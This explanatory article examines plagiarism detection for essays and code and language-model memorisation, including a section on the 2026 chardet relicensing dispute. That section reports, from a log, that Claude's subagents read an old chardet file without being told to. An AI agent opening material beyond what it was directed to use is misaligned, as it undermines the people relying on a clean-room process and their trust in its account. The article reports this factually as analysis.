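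Vendors also publish comparisons, which call for more caution. Scribbr's *Comparing Plagiarism Checker Tools* reports tests of 12 checkers, including Scribbr's own, in May and June 2024. In the company's ranking, *Best Plagiarism Checkers Compared*, the five lowest-placed products score between 1.7 and 2.0. The ranking doesn't measure detection alone, because the criteria included database size and ease of use.

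### What a similarity score measures

Most checkers summarise their report in a similarity score, roughly the percentage of the text that matches something in the index. If 90 words of the student's 600-word essay match, the score is 15 per cent. Those 90 words could be two quotations from a historian she credits, fifteen stock phrases of six words each, or a paragraph she took from a classmate. If she copied the whole essay from a thesis that isn't in the index, the score could be zero.

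Some vendors split the similarity score. The promotional article *StrikePlagiarism.com* (Reposo, 2025) describes two scores for each document, one for short overlapping fragments and one for longer stretches. This helps separate stock phrases from copied paragraphs, but both scores still depend on what the index contains.

The settings matter too. For *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, researchers had language models rewrite three scientific manuscripts and ran the results through iThenticate in August 2025:

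| Topic of the manuscript | Score without bibliography | Score with bibliography |
|---|---|---|
| Gum disease | 26% | 37% |
| Infertility | 19% | 21% |
| Chronic kidney disease | 14% | 25% |

The kidney manuscript scored lower than the infertility manuscript when the bibliography was excluded, but higher when it was included. No single source accounted for more than 5 per cent of any manuscript. The researchers concluded that none of the three would have triggered an automatic warning at a journal, because their scores without the bibliography were all below 30 per cent.

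*Self-Plagiarism and Redundant Publications* reports that a similarity score of 15 to 20 per cent may call for a closer look and that some journals use 10 per cent. These cut-offs are conventions, and authors often can't find out which one applies. In a review of 241 oncology journals, 207 said they used matching software or some other check, but almost none published information about scores.

Many false alarms are real matches with an innocent explanation. Schleimer and colleagues say that no MOSS user has ever reported a match caused by two different pieces having the same hash. Two honest essays on the First World War, however, may both contain "the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in Sarajevo", eight identical words that state a well-known fact. Comparing longer pieces reduces such matches but misses shorter copies. In informal trials with MOSS, Schleimer and colleagues found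 that pieces only slightly too short produced many obvious false alarms.

Some longer phrases are common as well. In a sample of 20,000 web pages, 82 per cent of the 50-character fingerprints occurred only once, but one 50-character string occurred 3,270 times. The most frequent strings came from menus, legal notices and repetitive text. A match with one of these is weak evidence of copying compared with a match with a string that occurs in only one other document.

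Plagiarism checkers can raise false alarms when they fail to recognise quotations. Foltynek and colleagues found that some checkers missed German or French quotation marks, or quotations marked by indentation. They judged that false alarms spoiled the reports of four of the 15 checkers.

Docoloc's vendor describes it as a system for finding "similarities between text documents on the Internet", without promising to judge whether they are plagiarism. Other vendors call their products plagiarism checkers. Foltynek and colleagues want vendors to stop reporting a single percentage, because institutions misuse it to decide cases. They suggest reporting the number of runs of matching text, their average length and the length of the longest one instead.

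Whatever figures a checker reports, someone has to read the matched passages next to their sources to see whether the student quoted, used a common phrase or copied. In the 2018–19 test, only four of the 15 checkers showed the two texts side by side on screen, and only Urkund did so in its downloadable report. The reader also has to work out which match is the real source. Many websites copy Wikipedia, and if the checker holds an old version of an article, one long copied passage may appear in the report as short matches with different sites.

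## Reworded, translated and restructured text

Each match in a checker's report starts from a run of identical text, and a student who rewords what she copies may leave no such runs. Suppose a website contains the sentence "The alliance system turned a local quarrel into a European war." A student might hand in either of these versions:

- Version A: "The alliance system transformed a local dispute into a European war."
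- Version B: "Because the great powers had promised to defend one another, a quarrel between two neighbours spread across Europe."

The original has eleven words and therefore nine 3-grams. Version A changes two words but shares only three of the nine 3-grams ("the alliance system", "into a European" and "a European war"), because each changed word belonged to three of them. Version B shares none, although it makes much the same claim. A student who had never seen the website could also have written version B.

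The more a copier changes, the less a checker has left to compare:

| What the copier changes | What still matches |
|---|---|
| Some of the words | Sentence structure, order of sentences, unchanged phrases |
| Sentence structure | Claims, names, numbers, technical terms |
| Language | Claims and their order, names, numbers, references |
| Order of the argument | Individual claims and the evidence for them |
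| Everything but the main idea | The idea |

Copied passages don't always correspond one-to-one with their sources. *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026) describes "merging plagiarism", in which one paragraph combines several source paragraphs, and "expanding plagiarism", in which several paragraphs come from one source paragraph.

### Searching by meaning

To find reworded copies, a checker can search for passages with similar meanings, a method called semantic retrieval. It usually works in three steps:

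1. The checker cuts every document in its corpus into passages and stores an embedding for each.
2. It computes an embedding for each passage of the essay and fetches the nearest stored ones, say the closest 50.
3. A slower and more accurate model reads the essay passage together with each candidate and judges whether one is a rewording of the other.

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two embeddings a and b:

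```
similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)
```

If each embedding had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, and (3, 4) and (4, −3) would have a similarity of 0.

The third step would be too slow without the second. Comparing every sentence of a 30-sentence essay with a corpus of 10 million passages would mean checking 300 million pairs. With 50 candidates per sentence, the slower model has to process only 1,500. But a source missed in the second step can't be checked in the third.

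Embeddings capture the subject of a passage better than its exact claim. *Rewrite the News* (Kuntur, Smirnova and colleagues, 2026) compared 500 pairs of short texts that people had judged to be paraphrases with 500 pairs judged not to be. The average embedding similarity was 0.81 for the paraphrases and 0.78 for the other pairs. One of the failed paraphrases changed a speaker who could "easily believe" something into one who could not believe it.

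### What a looser threshold costs

The checker reports a match when the similarity between two texts exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches copies that are more heavily disguised, but it also flags more independent texts on the same subject. The trade-off is between recall, the share of copied passages that the checker finds, and precision, the share of its reports that are correct.

*Cross-Language Plagiarism Detection* (Bakhteev, Chekhovich and colleagues, 2021) gives a rough idea of how common disguised copying is. The researchers compared academic works from 25 universities in France, Germany, Portugal, Spain and Sweden with 50 million web documents. They found a significant amount of text reused from other languages in 103 of 10,202 works, or about 1 per cent. The researchers, who worked for a company that sells a plagiarism checker, call the result preliminary. The true share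 could be higher or lower, because their system must have missed some cases and may have flagged others wrongly.

Suppose, then, that a checker compares 10,000 theses with 50 million documents, and that 100 of the theses each contain a disguised copy from one document. There are 500 billion pairs to compare, so even a tiny error rate produces many false matches. The error rates here are invented:

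| Threshold | Unrelated pairs wrongly matched | False matches | Copied theses found | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1 in a billion | 500 | 50 | 9% |
| Medium | 1 in 100 million | 5,000 | 70 | 1.4% |
| Loose | 1 in 10 million | 50,000 | 90 | 0.2% |

The loose threshold finds 40 more copied theses than the strict one but adds 49,500 false matches. A stronger model can remove most of these. If it rejects 99 per cent of the false matches and keeps 90 per cent of the correct ones, 500 false matches and 81 correct ones remain, and someone still has to read all 581 pairs of documents. That is 31 more copied theses than the strict threshold found, with the same number of false matches.

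The stronger model also makes more mistakes on texts that are close in meaning. *A Simple and Effective Method of Cross-Lingual Plagiarism Detection* (Avetisyan, Malajyan and colleagues, 2023) tested a model that decides whether an English and a Russian sentence are translations of each other. Its precision was 0.93 when the sentences in non-translated pairs mostly resembled each other in wording, but fell to 0.72 when they were close in meaning. Recall stayed at about 0.9.

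Independent news reports often match. Kuntur and colleagues tried to identify which foreign reports journalists at the Slovenian Press Agency had reused in their English articles. They compared 1,037 of the agency's articles with 237,551 articles from 15 foreign agencies, in seven languages, and counted two sentences published on the same day as a match if their similarity was above 0.6. This gave 8,432 pairs. In 4,428 of them, the Slovenian article already existed when the agency received the foreign one, so the researchers discarded these pairs as false alarms. The remaining 4,004 may include more false alarms, since an earlier report on the same event can match without being the source.

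A much higher threshold would have removed many of these false alarms but also many real cases. When Kuntur and colleagues tried the method on English texts with known reuse, the reused sentences had an average similarity of only 0.63.

### Tests on reworded text

Some researchers have tried to recognise rewording without looking for the source. In *Identifying Machine-Paraphrased Plagiarism*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2021) reworded research papers, theses and Wikipedia articles with two paraphrasing tools, SpinBot and SpinnerChief, then trained models to tell the reworded texts from the originals. The abstract, reprinted in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, reports F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number. The best model scored 99.7 per cent on SpinBot's texts and 71.6 per cent on SpinnerChief's, while human judges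 scored 78.4 and 65.6 per cent.

These tools predate today's chatbots. Many people now use language models to polish their own writing, so signs that software reworded a text are weak evidence of copying and don't help a teacher find the source.

The organisers of PAN, a series of competitions in text analysis, revived their plagiarism task in 2025. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025* (Greiner-Petter, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset, which contains 78,038 pairs of scientific papers on similar subjects. In about 54,000 pairs, the organisers used a language model to reword paragraphs from one paper and inserted them into the other. In another 19,000, a model reworded some of a paper's own paragraphs, so a checker that flagged them would raise a false alarm.

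The software had to find the copied paragraphs and match each with its source. The organisers also ran it on data from their 2012 competition:

| Method | Recall, 2025 data | Precision, 2025 data | Recall, 2012 data | Precision, 2012 data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching n-grams | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.93 |
| Linq embeddings | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Llama embeddings | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.02 |

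N-gram matching missed nearly all the reworded paragraphs. Linq, an embedding model made for text retrieval, found most of them, but more than half of its flags were wrong. With embeddings from Llama, a general language model, the software flagged innocent reworded paragraphs about twice as often as copied ones. Greiner-Petter and colleagues attribute this to the similar subjects of the two papers in each pair.

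On the older data, n-gram matching had higher precision than Linq, but not higher recall. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the embedding methods, because they compared whole paragraphs and the older data wasn't built around paragraphs. But the teams' own entries also did much worse on the older data, so a good score on one kind of copying is weak evidence that a method will detect another kind.

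In 2025 the software already knew which paper to compare with which. In 2026 it had to find the sources among 100,000 articles. Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026*, describe how language models merged two to four real papers into a new one, and how the organisers selected 200 of the results. Each method returned a ranked list of possible sources:

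| Method | Sources among the first 10 results | Sources among the first 100 results |
|---|---|---|
| Team JLP, the winner | 85.4% | 96.3% |
| BM25 | 57.7% | 78.2% |
| Linq embeddings | 44.5% | 72.6% |
| Matching numbers | 17.0% | 22.0% |

BM25, an older method, ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. It beat Linq, probably because technical terms in physics and computer science often survive heavy rewording. Team JLP combined BM25 with embeddings and searched for each sentence separately. In its trials, searching by sentence worked better than searching for longer passages.

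The 2026 scores do not measure false alarms on honest papers, because all 200 papers had sources in the collection. The organisers had also favoured papers that kept recoverable traces of their sources. They did not apply this selection to a second set of 543 papers, each of which a single model wrote from three sources in one step. On this set, the best method placed 79.7 per cent of the sources among its first ten results, although JLP did not take part. Correct sources tended to appear lower in the lists, and on some papers no method succeeded.

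### Translated text

Commercial checkers have done especially badly on translations. In *Testing of support tools for plagiarism detection*, 14 of the 15 checkers averaged 0.5 points or less out of 5 on translated text. The exception, Akademia, compares meanings and lets the user choose the source language, but averaged only 1.1. For some languages, the other checkers matched nothing in the translated documents except the references.

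A plagiarism checker can also flag translated text without tracing it to the original. *A Survey of Plagiarism Detection Systems* (2022) reports a test in English, French and Arabic in which no checker found a source in its original language. Some flagged translated text, but only because a translation was already online. For example, the checkers returned an Arabic Wikipedia page as the source, although that page was itself a translation of the English one.

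Experimental systems do much better. Avetisyan and colleagues' system replaces each word with a code for its most common meaning, so "dog" and the Spanish "perro" get the same code. It then uses BM25 to fetch 50 candidate passages, and a multilingual model compares them with the suspicious text sentence by sentence. In one trial with Russian documents, about 10 per cent of the sources were not among the 50 candidates, so the model could not recognise them.

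For the full test, the researchers automatically generated 400 documents in each of five languages, with passages taken from a collection of 120,000 English texts:

| Language | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| French | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Russian | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Armenian | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| German | 0.71 | 0.64 |

Avetisyan and colleagues suspect that results were worst for German because of its compound words. The test was easier than real checking in one respect, because the collection contained every source.

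### Borrowed ideas

Suppose the student keeps only the website's idea that alliances turned a local quarrel into a European war. Even a checker that could match ideas perfectly would find this one in many books. She could have taken it from the website, heard it in a lecture or worked it out herself. Fishman's definition of plagiarism requires an identifiable source, and an idea this common has too many possible sources to identify hers.

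Copying is easier to detect when the ideas are specific. If an essay made five unusual claims in the same order as a website and supported each with the same example, coincidence would be unlikely. But there is no agreed number of shared claims at which ordinary influence becomes copying. Even experts can overlook a borrowed idea. *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) describes an AI-written research proposal that reviewers traced to its source only when they were looking for plagiarism.

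After the 2025 competition, Greiner-Petter and colleagues proposed that future checkers compare the structure of papers and their chains of reasoning. That might catch more disguised copies, but two independently written papers on the same problem can also contain similar reasoning.

In the 2026 competition, a model received two papers to merge, one about turning stories into videos with AI and the other about software that analyses images. It produced a paper about digital health tools and mental well-being. No method found either source, and the organisers, who knew the sources, saw no obvious connection to them when they read the generated paper. Greiner-Petter and colleagues also doubted whether some of the 543 papers in the second set contained enough of their sources to count as plagiarism. They had no clear answer, so they left that set out of the main evaluation.

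## Copied programs that look different, and different programs that look copied

A program is easier to disguise than an essay. A copier can change the comments and rename the variables without affecting what the program does. She can also run it after each change to see whether it still works.

Suppose the student's next assignment is a Python function that returns the marks above the class average. A classmate writes this:

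```
def above_average(marks):
    total = 0
    count = 0
    for m in marks:
        total = total + m
        count = count + 1
    mean = total / count
    result = []
    for m in marks:
        if m > mean:
            result.append(m)
    return result
```

The student copies it, renames everything and moves some lines:

```
def pick(xs):
    out = []
    n = 0
    s = 0
    for x in xs:
        n = n + 1
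        s = s + x
    avg = s / n
    for x in xs:
        if x > avg:
            out.append(x)
    return out
```

A third student, who has seen neither version, writes:

```
def above_average(marks):
    mean = sum(marks) / len(marks)
    return [m for m in marks if m > mean]
```

A checker can compare the three as tokens, which for programs are labels for the kinds of statement they contain. Names and numbers disappear. With `SET` for storing a value and `END` for the end of a block, a simplified version looks like this:

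```
Classmate:    DEF SET SET LOOP SET SET END SET SET LOOP IF CALL END END RETURN END
Copy:         DEF SET SET SET LOOP SET SET END SET LOOP IF CALL END END RETURN END
Independent:  DEF SET CALL CALL RETURN LOOP IF END END END
```

The classmate's function and the copy share a run of eight tokens and another of six, which cover 14 of the 16 tokens in each. The independent version shares no run longer than two tokens with the classmate's.

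The checker can also compare syntax trees, which show how the parts of a program nest. The top of the classmate's tree has seven branches: four statements that store a value, two loops and the return. The copy has the same seven branches in a different order, so a checker that ignores order will find the two trees identical. The independent version has only two branches.

Comparing behaviour doesn't help, because all three functions return the same result for every non-empty list of whole numbers. Given the marks 40, 58, 72 and 90, for example, each returns 72 and 90. Given an empty list, each stops with a divide-by-zero error.

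### MOSS and JPlag

The two best-known checkers for programming assignments, MOSS and JPlag, ignore names and layout. MOSS compares fingerprints selected by winnowing. *Evaluating the robustness of source code plagiarism detection tools* (2021) describes how JPlag tries to cover one program with runs of tokens from the other. JPlag ignores runs below a minimum length, which is 12 tokens by default for Python. If its tokens were as coarse as those above, it would report no match between the classmate's function and the copy, because their longest shared run is eight tokens. The minimum removes many accidental matches, and most assignments are much longer than one function.

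JPlag's score is based on the share of a program's tokens that match the other program, and this share can differ greatly between the two. If a program of 10,000 tokens includes a pasted copy of a whole 1,000-token program, the match covers 100 per cent of the shorter program and 10 per cent of the longer one. Users therefore have to know whether a score is the average or the larger of the two shares.

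Automatic tools can now disguise a copied program well in less time than a student would need to do the assignment. People used to assume that disguising it took longer. One kind of tool inserts statements that have no effect, such as `k = 0` where nothing uses `k`, until no run of code shared with the original is long enough for a plagiarism detector to count as a match.

Sağlam and Schmid (2025), in *Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI*, tested two defences that they had helped to develop for JPlag. Token sequence normalization works out which statements depend on which, deletes the dead ones and puts the rest in a standard order. Subsequence match merging joins neighbouring matches across small gaps. These are the median similarities for one assignment, a game of tic-tac-toe in Java:

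| Pair of programs | JPlag alone | With both defences |
|---|---|---|
| Two unrelated student programs | 6% | 8% |
| Original and copy with dead statements | 5% | 99.5% |
| Original and automatically restructured copy | 14% | 25% |
| Original and copy rewritten by GPT-4 | 28% | 38% |
| Two programs GPT-4 wrote from the assignment text | 21% | 28% |

In Java, the defences almost completely undo the insertion of dead statements. In C++, the copies reached about 74 per cent similarity, still far above unrelated programs. Results for GPT-4's rewrites varied widely, partly because the 15 prompts ranged from small changes to a full reimplementation. On one of the C++ assignments, the defences didn't help against GPT-4 at all, and today's models are much better at programming.

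The last row of the table compares two programs that GPT-4 wrote from the assignment text in separate attempts. They resemble each other slightly more than a restructured copy resembles its original. A score of 25 per cent could therefore mean that one student disguised another's program, or that both students asked the same model for a solution.

### Why behaviour cannot settle the matter

A checker that compared what programs do, instead of how they look, would see through every disguise that keeps a program working. But no checker can do this for all programs. Take these two functions, where `sum_of_two_primes` tests whether a number is the sum of two primes:

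```
def f(n):
    return 0

def g(n):
    if n > 2 and n % 2 == 0 and not sum_of_two_primes(n):
        return 1
    return 0
```

One program answers "yes" for every whole number. Another answers "no" for any even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and "yes" for every other whole number. The two programs behave alike exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true. A checker that could always decide whether two programs behave alike would therefore settle the conjecture, along with many other open problems in mathematics.

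Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, applies to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack, such as "returns the same result as this sorting program on every list". It states that no program can decide correctly, for every program, whether that program has the property.

For the sorting example, the proof relies on Alan Turing's result that no program can decide whether an arbitrary program P will ever stop. Given P, we can write a new program that runs P, ignores its result and then sorts the list. This new program behaves exactly like the sorting program if P stops, and never returns anything if P runs forever. A checker that could tell whether the two programs behave alike could therefore tell whether P stops, which is impossible.

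The theorem doesn't prevent a checker from succeeding on particular programs, and for functions as short as the three above a proof is easy. For larger programs people usually rely on tests, which cover only some inputs.

All correct solutions to an assignment behave alike, so even a perfect comparison of behaviour wouldn't identify copies. Shared mistakes are better evidence. If two programs both return the wrong answer for a list of exactly 17 marks, and nothing in the assignment explains it, one student probably copied from the other. The four fictitious listings that Rural planted in its telephone directory could reveal copying in the same way.

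### Coincidence

Programs can also match in wording by accident. Unlike most sentences, a short function has only a few natural forms. Many Python programmers would write the third student's version almost word for word. Suppose there are ten equally common ways to write the function. A class of 200 students has 19,900 pairs of students, and about 1,990 of those pairs would have matching programs without any copying.

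A match between two short functions may prove nothing, but longer programs are much less likely to match by chance. If an assignment needs 20 such functions and students choose the form of each independently, the chance that two given students agree on all 20 is one in 10²⁰. The real chance is higher because the choices aren't independent. A student who likes one style tends to use it throughout, and a teacher may have shown the whole class the same pattern. Even so, a match across hundreds of lines usually needs an explanation.

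Programs for the same task also share features that the task requires, which can look like signs of copying. Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026), in *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, had AI agents rewrite six open-source projects. The rewrites kept 54 per cent of the originals' external libraries, while unrelated projects shared only 10 per cent. One of the researchers then wrote a new program for each of the six tasks from a description and a set of tests, without copying from the original. These programs also used 54 per cent of the originals' libraries. Anyone who writes face-swapping software, for example, is likely to need the same image-processing libraries. The comparison is rough because there was only one such program per task, but it shows why a checker should compare a suspected copy with independent programs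 for the same task.

### What coding assistants check

GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant that suggests code as programmers type, was trained on billions of lines of public code and can produce passages that match it. According to GitHub's *Preview* (2022), the company introduced a filter in June 2022 that lets users block any suggestion with 150 or more characters that match public code, ignoring spaces. The classmate's function has exactly 150 characters without spaces. The third student's has 78, too few to trigger the filter without some of the surrounding code. GitHub describes the filter as ignoring only spacing, so changing a few variable names would probably avoid a match.

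Blocking a Copilot suggestion that matches public code doesn't tell the programmer where the code came from. GitHub (2023) therefore announced a second option, code referencing, which shows the suggestion and lists the public repositories that contain the code, along with their licences. GitHub says that matches typically occur in less than 1 per cent of suggestions. That figure covers only near-exact matches in public repositories on GitHub, so the remaining suggestions may include reworded copies. Copilot doesn't search private repositories or code hosted elsewhere, and it doesn't check suggestions that appear as the programmer types if she has altered them.

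Researchers have also studied whether generated code complies with the licences of the code it resembles. LiCoEval, a 2024 benchmark, uses code similarity to check whether a model's output matches code in its training set. Most companies don't publish their training data, so *CodeGenLink* (2025) presents a tool that searches the web for similar code instead. The tool compares each page it finds with the generated code and reports the licence of likely matches. Its developers warn that language models suggest many links, but few are likely to lead to the code's true origin.

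### The chardet dispute

In 2026 programmers argued over whether a low similarity score can show that a program is independent of an earlier one. They were arguing about chardet, a Python library that guesses which character encoding a text uses. Mark Pilgrim published it in 2006 under the LGPL, a copyleft licence that lets anyone use and change the code but requires modified versions to carry the same licence. Dan Blanchard has maintained the library since 2012. In early March 2026 he released version 7.0.0, which Anthropic's model Claude had written to his specifications in five days. He put it under the MIT licence, which has no such requirement.

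Pilgrim objected that this violated the LGPL. *Can coding agents relicense open source through a "clean room" implementation* (Willison, 2026) quotes his comment that calling the new version a "complete rewrite" was irrelevant, because the maintainers had had "ample exposure" to the old code. Clean-room development requires keeping people who know the old code away from the writing of the new code, and Blanchard admitted that he had not done this. He argued that this separation is only a way to produce independent code, and that he could measure independence directly. JPlag had found a maximum similarity of 1.29 per cent between the new version and the previous one.

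In a later post, Blanchard published fuller results from three tools:

- JPlag put the similarity between versions 6.0.0 and 7.0.0 at 0.04 per cent on average and 1.30 per cent at most. It found three matches, with 47 tokens in total. One consisted of import statements, another set up command-line options, and the third paired a list of language codes with a series of unrelated variables.
- Copydetect, which uses winnowing, gave an average of 3.3 per cent. The highest figure for a single file was 59 per cent, for a three-line start-up file of a kind that most Python packages have. It also matched a table of equivalent encodings and some code that counts null bytes. Blanchard says that anyone solving the problem would need these.
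- Git blame, a command that shows who last changed each line, attributed none of the new version's lines to Pilgrim. In version 6.0.0 it had attributed 1,207 to him.

The JPlag average means little here because version 6.0.0 had about 293,000 lines and version 7.0.0 only about 4,000. The average between versions 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 was 3.3 per cent, although the detection code had carried over unchanged. The maximum for that pair was 80 per cent, which makes it a more useful measure. The git blame result is also weak evidence, because the command can trace copied lines but not rewritten ones.

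Corbet (2026) explained the main objection to all such measurements in *The relicensing of chardet*. If someone had a language model translate chardet into Lisp, a very different programming language, the similarity would be low, yet most people would agree that the new code was derived from the old. A model can also rewrite code in a different style in the same language.

Moumoula and colleagues tested this objection. They gave three AI agents working copies of six Python projects and told them to rewrite each project with a new architecture. Each agent did this three times per project, which produced 54 rewrites. The agents could read the original the whole time, so none of the rewrites was independent. Even so, 42 had an average JPlag similarity below 25 per cent, and 34 of those also passed tests that compared their behaviour with the original's. The tests ran only 20 to 58 per cent of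 the lines in each original, so the behaviour may differ in the rest of the code.

Unrelated rewrites in the study were up to 10.5 per cent similar to each other, and 22 of the 54 rewrites were no more similar than that to their own original. Moumoula and colleagues conclude that chardet's 1.29 per cent could come from independent work or from a rewrite by someone who had the original open. The lowest score in their study was 1.8 per cent, slightly above chardet's. But two unrelated rewrites typically scored about 3 per cent, and differences below that level are weak evidence about copying.

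The scores also varied from one attempt to the next. On a project called Algo, one agent, given the same instructions three times, produced rewrites that were 48, 2 and 39 per cent similar to the original. For every combination of project and agent, at least one of the three attempts scored below 25 per cent. So a person who wants a low score can run the agent several times and publish only the rewrite with the lowest score. Nothing suggests that Blanchard did this, but a reader who sees only the score can't rule it out.

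Blanchard's post replies to his critics with two further kinds of evidence, the first of which is the program's design. The old versions ran dozens of detectors side by side, each keeping its own running score, while the new one passes the text through 12 stages that narrow down the candidates. He found similar techniques in detectors that Google, IBM and a Firefox developer had built separately, and argues that the nature of the problem leads people to use them. The change in design is stronger evidence that the old structure did not survive than the JPlag score is. But it doesn't show that the new version was written without help from the old one, because the agents in the experiment also redesigned programs they could read.

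The second is a log of every time Claude read old chardet code during the rewrite. In his first reply, Blanchard had said that he started in an empty repository with no access to the old source tree. But the log shows that Claude read several old files, some on his instructions. In the most serious case, Claude's subagents (helper programs it starts for smaller tasks) read a file from version 6.0.0 without being told to. Blanchard had written 510 of the file's 567 lines himself, and the new detection code had been finished two days earlier. According to the log, Claude never opened the files that contained the old detection methods.

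The log doesn't show what Claude had learned earlier. Blanchard says Claude's training data included chardet. Without looking anything up, Claude described the old design in detail, though with mistakes and some invented names. Blanchard argues the similarity results show that Claude didn't reproduce the code. The results make long verbatim copying unlikely, but they can't show how much Claude's knowledge of the old program helped it write the new one.

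Blanchard's measurements carry more weight on the narrower question of copyright. Richard Fontana, who co-wrote the LGPL's third version, saw no basis for requiring version 7.0.0 to use that licence, because as far as he knew nobody had identified protected material from earlier versions in it. In *The Chardet Controversy*, Meeker thinks this is probably the right legal analysis. Fontana's argument depends on what remains of the earlier versions in the new code, whereas Pilgrim's objection was about what its makers had seen.

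According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (June 2026), nobody had yet taken the dispute to court. In a discussion among developers of the Linux distribution Fedora, one offered to keep chardet at version 6.0.0 for now and expected more cases like it.

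## What language models reproduce from their training data

Blanchard could log the old chardet files that Claude opened, but not what Claude had retained from training. Language models store some training texts closely enough to reproduce them, occasionally for pages. Researchers call this memorisation. A model regurgitates when it outputs a memorised text, whether or not the user asked for it. A student who gets her essay from a model may therefore hand in somebody else's sentences without having seen the source.

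### Testing for memorisation

The usual test, called extraction, starts with a passage from the training corpus, typically 100 tokens long. Researchers give the model the first 50 tokens, the prefix, and check whether it continues with the other 50. In the simplest version, the model always picks the most likely next token, so each prefix has only one continuation and the result for each passage is yes or no.

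Language models reproduce more of their training data when the model is larger, when a passage appears more often in the corpus, and when the prompt includes more of the text that precedes the passage. Carlini and colleagues (2022) found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that all three relationships are roughly log-linear. For example, going from 10 repetitions to 100 adds about as much extracted text as going from 1 to 10.

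In normal use, a model picks its tokens partly at random, so the same prefix can lead to many continuations. Researchers can calculate how likely the original one is by multiplying the probabilities of its 50 tokens:

```
p = P(token 51 | tokens 1–50) × P(token 52 | tokens 1–51) × ... × P(token 100 | tokens 1–99)
```

If each token in a 50-token continuation has a probability of 90 per cent, the whole continuation has a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. At 99 per cent per token, it is about 60 per cent. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) counts a passage as extracted if the model's probability of reproducing it is at least 0.1 per cent, or about once in 1,000 attempts. Reaching that threshold requires an average of 87 per cent per token, which is very high for 50 tokens in a row.

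A test for exact continuations overlooks near-copies. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 1 13B, an early model from Meta, the start of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. They counted a continuation as a near-copy if it could be turned into the original by inserting, deleting or replacing at most five tokens. The exact continuation had a probability of 14 per cent, and two slightly different versions had probabilities of 15 and 7 per cent. Together, the exact continuation and all the near-copies they found had a probability of at least 72 per cent. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) accordingly describes memorisation as a property of the model's probability distribution, which can favour many versions of a passage at once.

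A model can also reproduce a passage it hasn't memorized if the text is easy to predict. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compared Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2 32B's training corpus with similar passages that appeared later. The model reproduced endings of only ten tokens for about 7.5 per cent of the training passages and 1.8 per cent of the new ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions were false alarms.

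They propose to rank each passage's score, such as its probability, against the scores of N comparable passages that the model cannot have seen:

```
p-value = (1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) / (N + 1)
```

If 4 of 999 unseen passages score at least as high as the passage in question, its p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.5 per cent. Researchers who claim memorisation only when the p-value is 1 per cent or less will wrongly claim it for at most 1 per cent of comparable unseen passages. This limit depends on how well the unseen passages match those being tested. The test can also miss passages that the model has memorised, because this prefix may not bring them out, and the 1 per cent limit doesn't cover those errors.

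Without such a comparison, a test can seem to detect memorisation without being good evidence of it. An older method seemed to show that Llama 2 13B had memorised a saying by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. Cooper and Swanberg's team got the same result with a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained.

Tests for memorized code also need a reference model for comparison. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026), OLMo-3-32B completed 1.6 per cent of a set of Python functions nearly word for word, but a reference model did so for 1.2 per cent. The functions that OLMo reproduced and the reference model did not made up only 0.5 per cent of the set. The reference model's rate may be this high because any good model can predict boilerplate, or because its own training data contained near-identical code.

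### Whole books

The 2025 study by Cooper and colleagues covered 200 books and 14 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that Meta and other developers used for training. The researchers moved through each book ten characters at a time, tested a 100-token passage at every step, and worked out how much of the book lay in endings that the model would reproduce with a given probability:

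| Model | Book | Probability of at least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
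| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Llama 3.1 70B reproduced only about 0.6 per cent of random passages from Books3, but far more of some books, such as *Harry Potter*. Starting from that book's first few words, researchers got the model to generate a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages. For most of the 200 books tested, less than 2 per cent of the text was extractable. The sample can't show how common heavy memorisation is, because the researchers picked only half of the books at random and deliberately included popular ones in the other half.

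They also ran the test on Phi 4, a model not trained on whole copyrighted books. They found extractable text in only four places in Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These contained famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and from a speech by Barack Obama, which Phi 4 had probably picked up elsewhere. A checker who found one of these lines in both the model's output and Coates's book would be wrong to name the book as the source.

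How much training text can be extracted from a model depends on the length of the prefix used to prompt it. About 12.5 per cent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prefixes, and nearly 80 per cent with 800-token prefixes. A test using only the short prefixes would have missed most of the extractable text.

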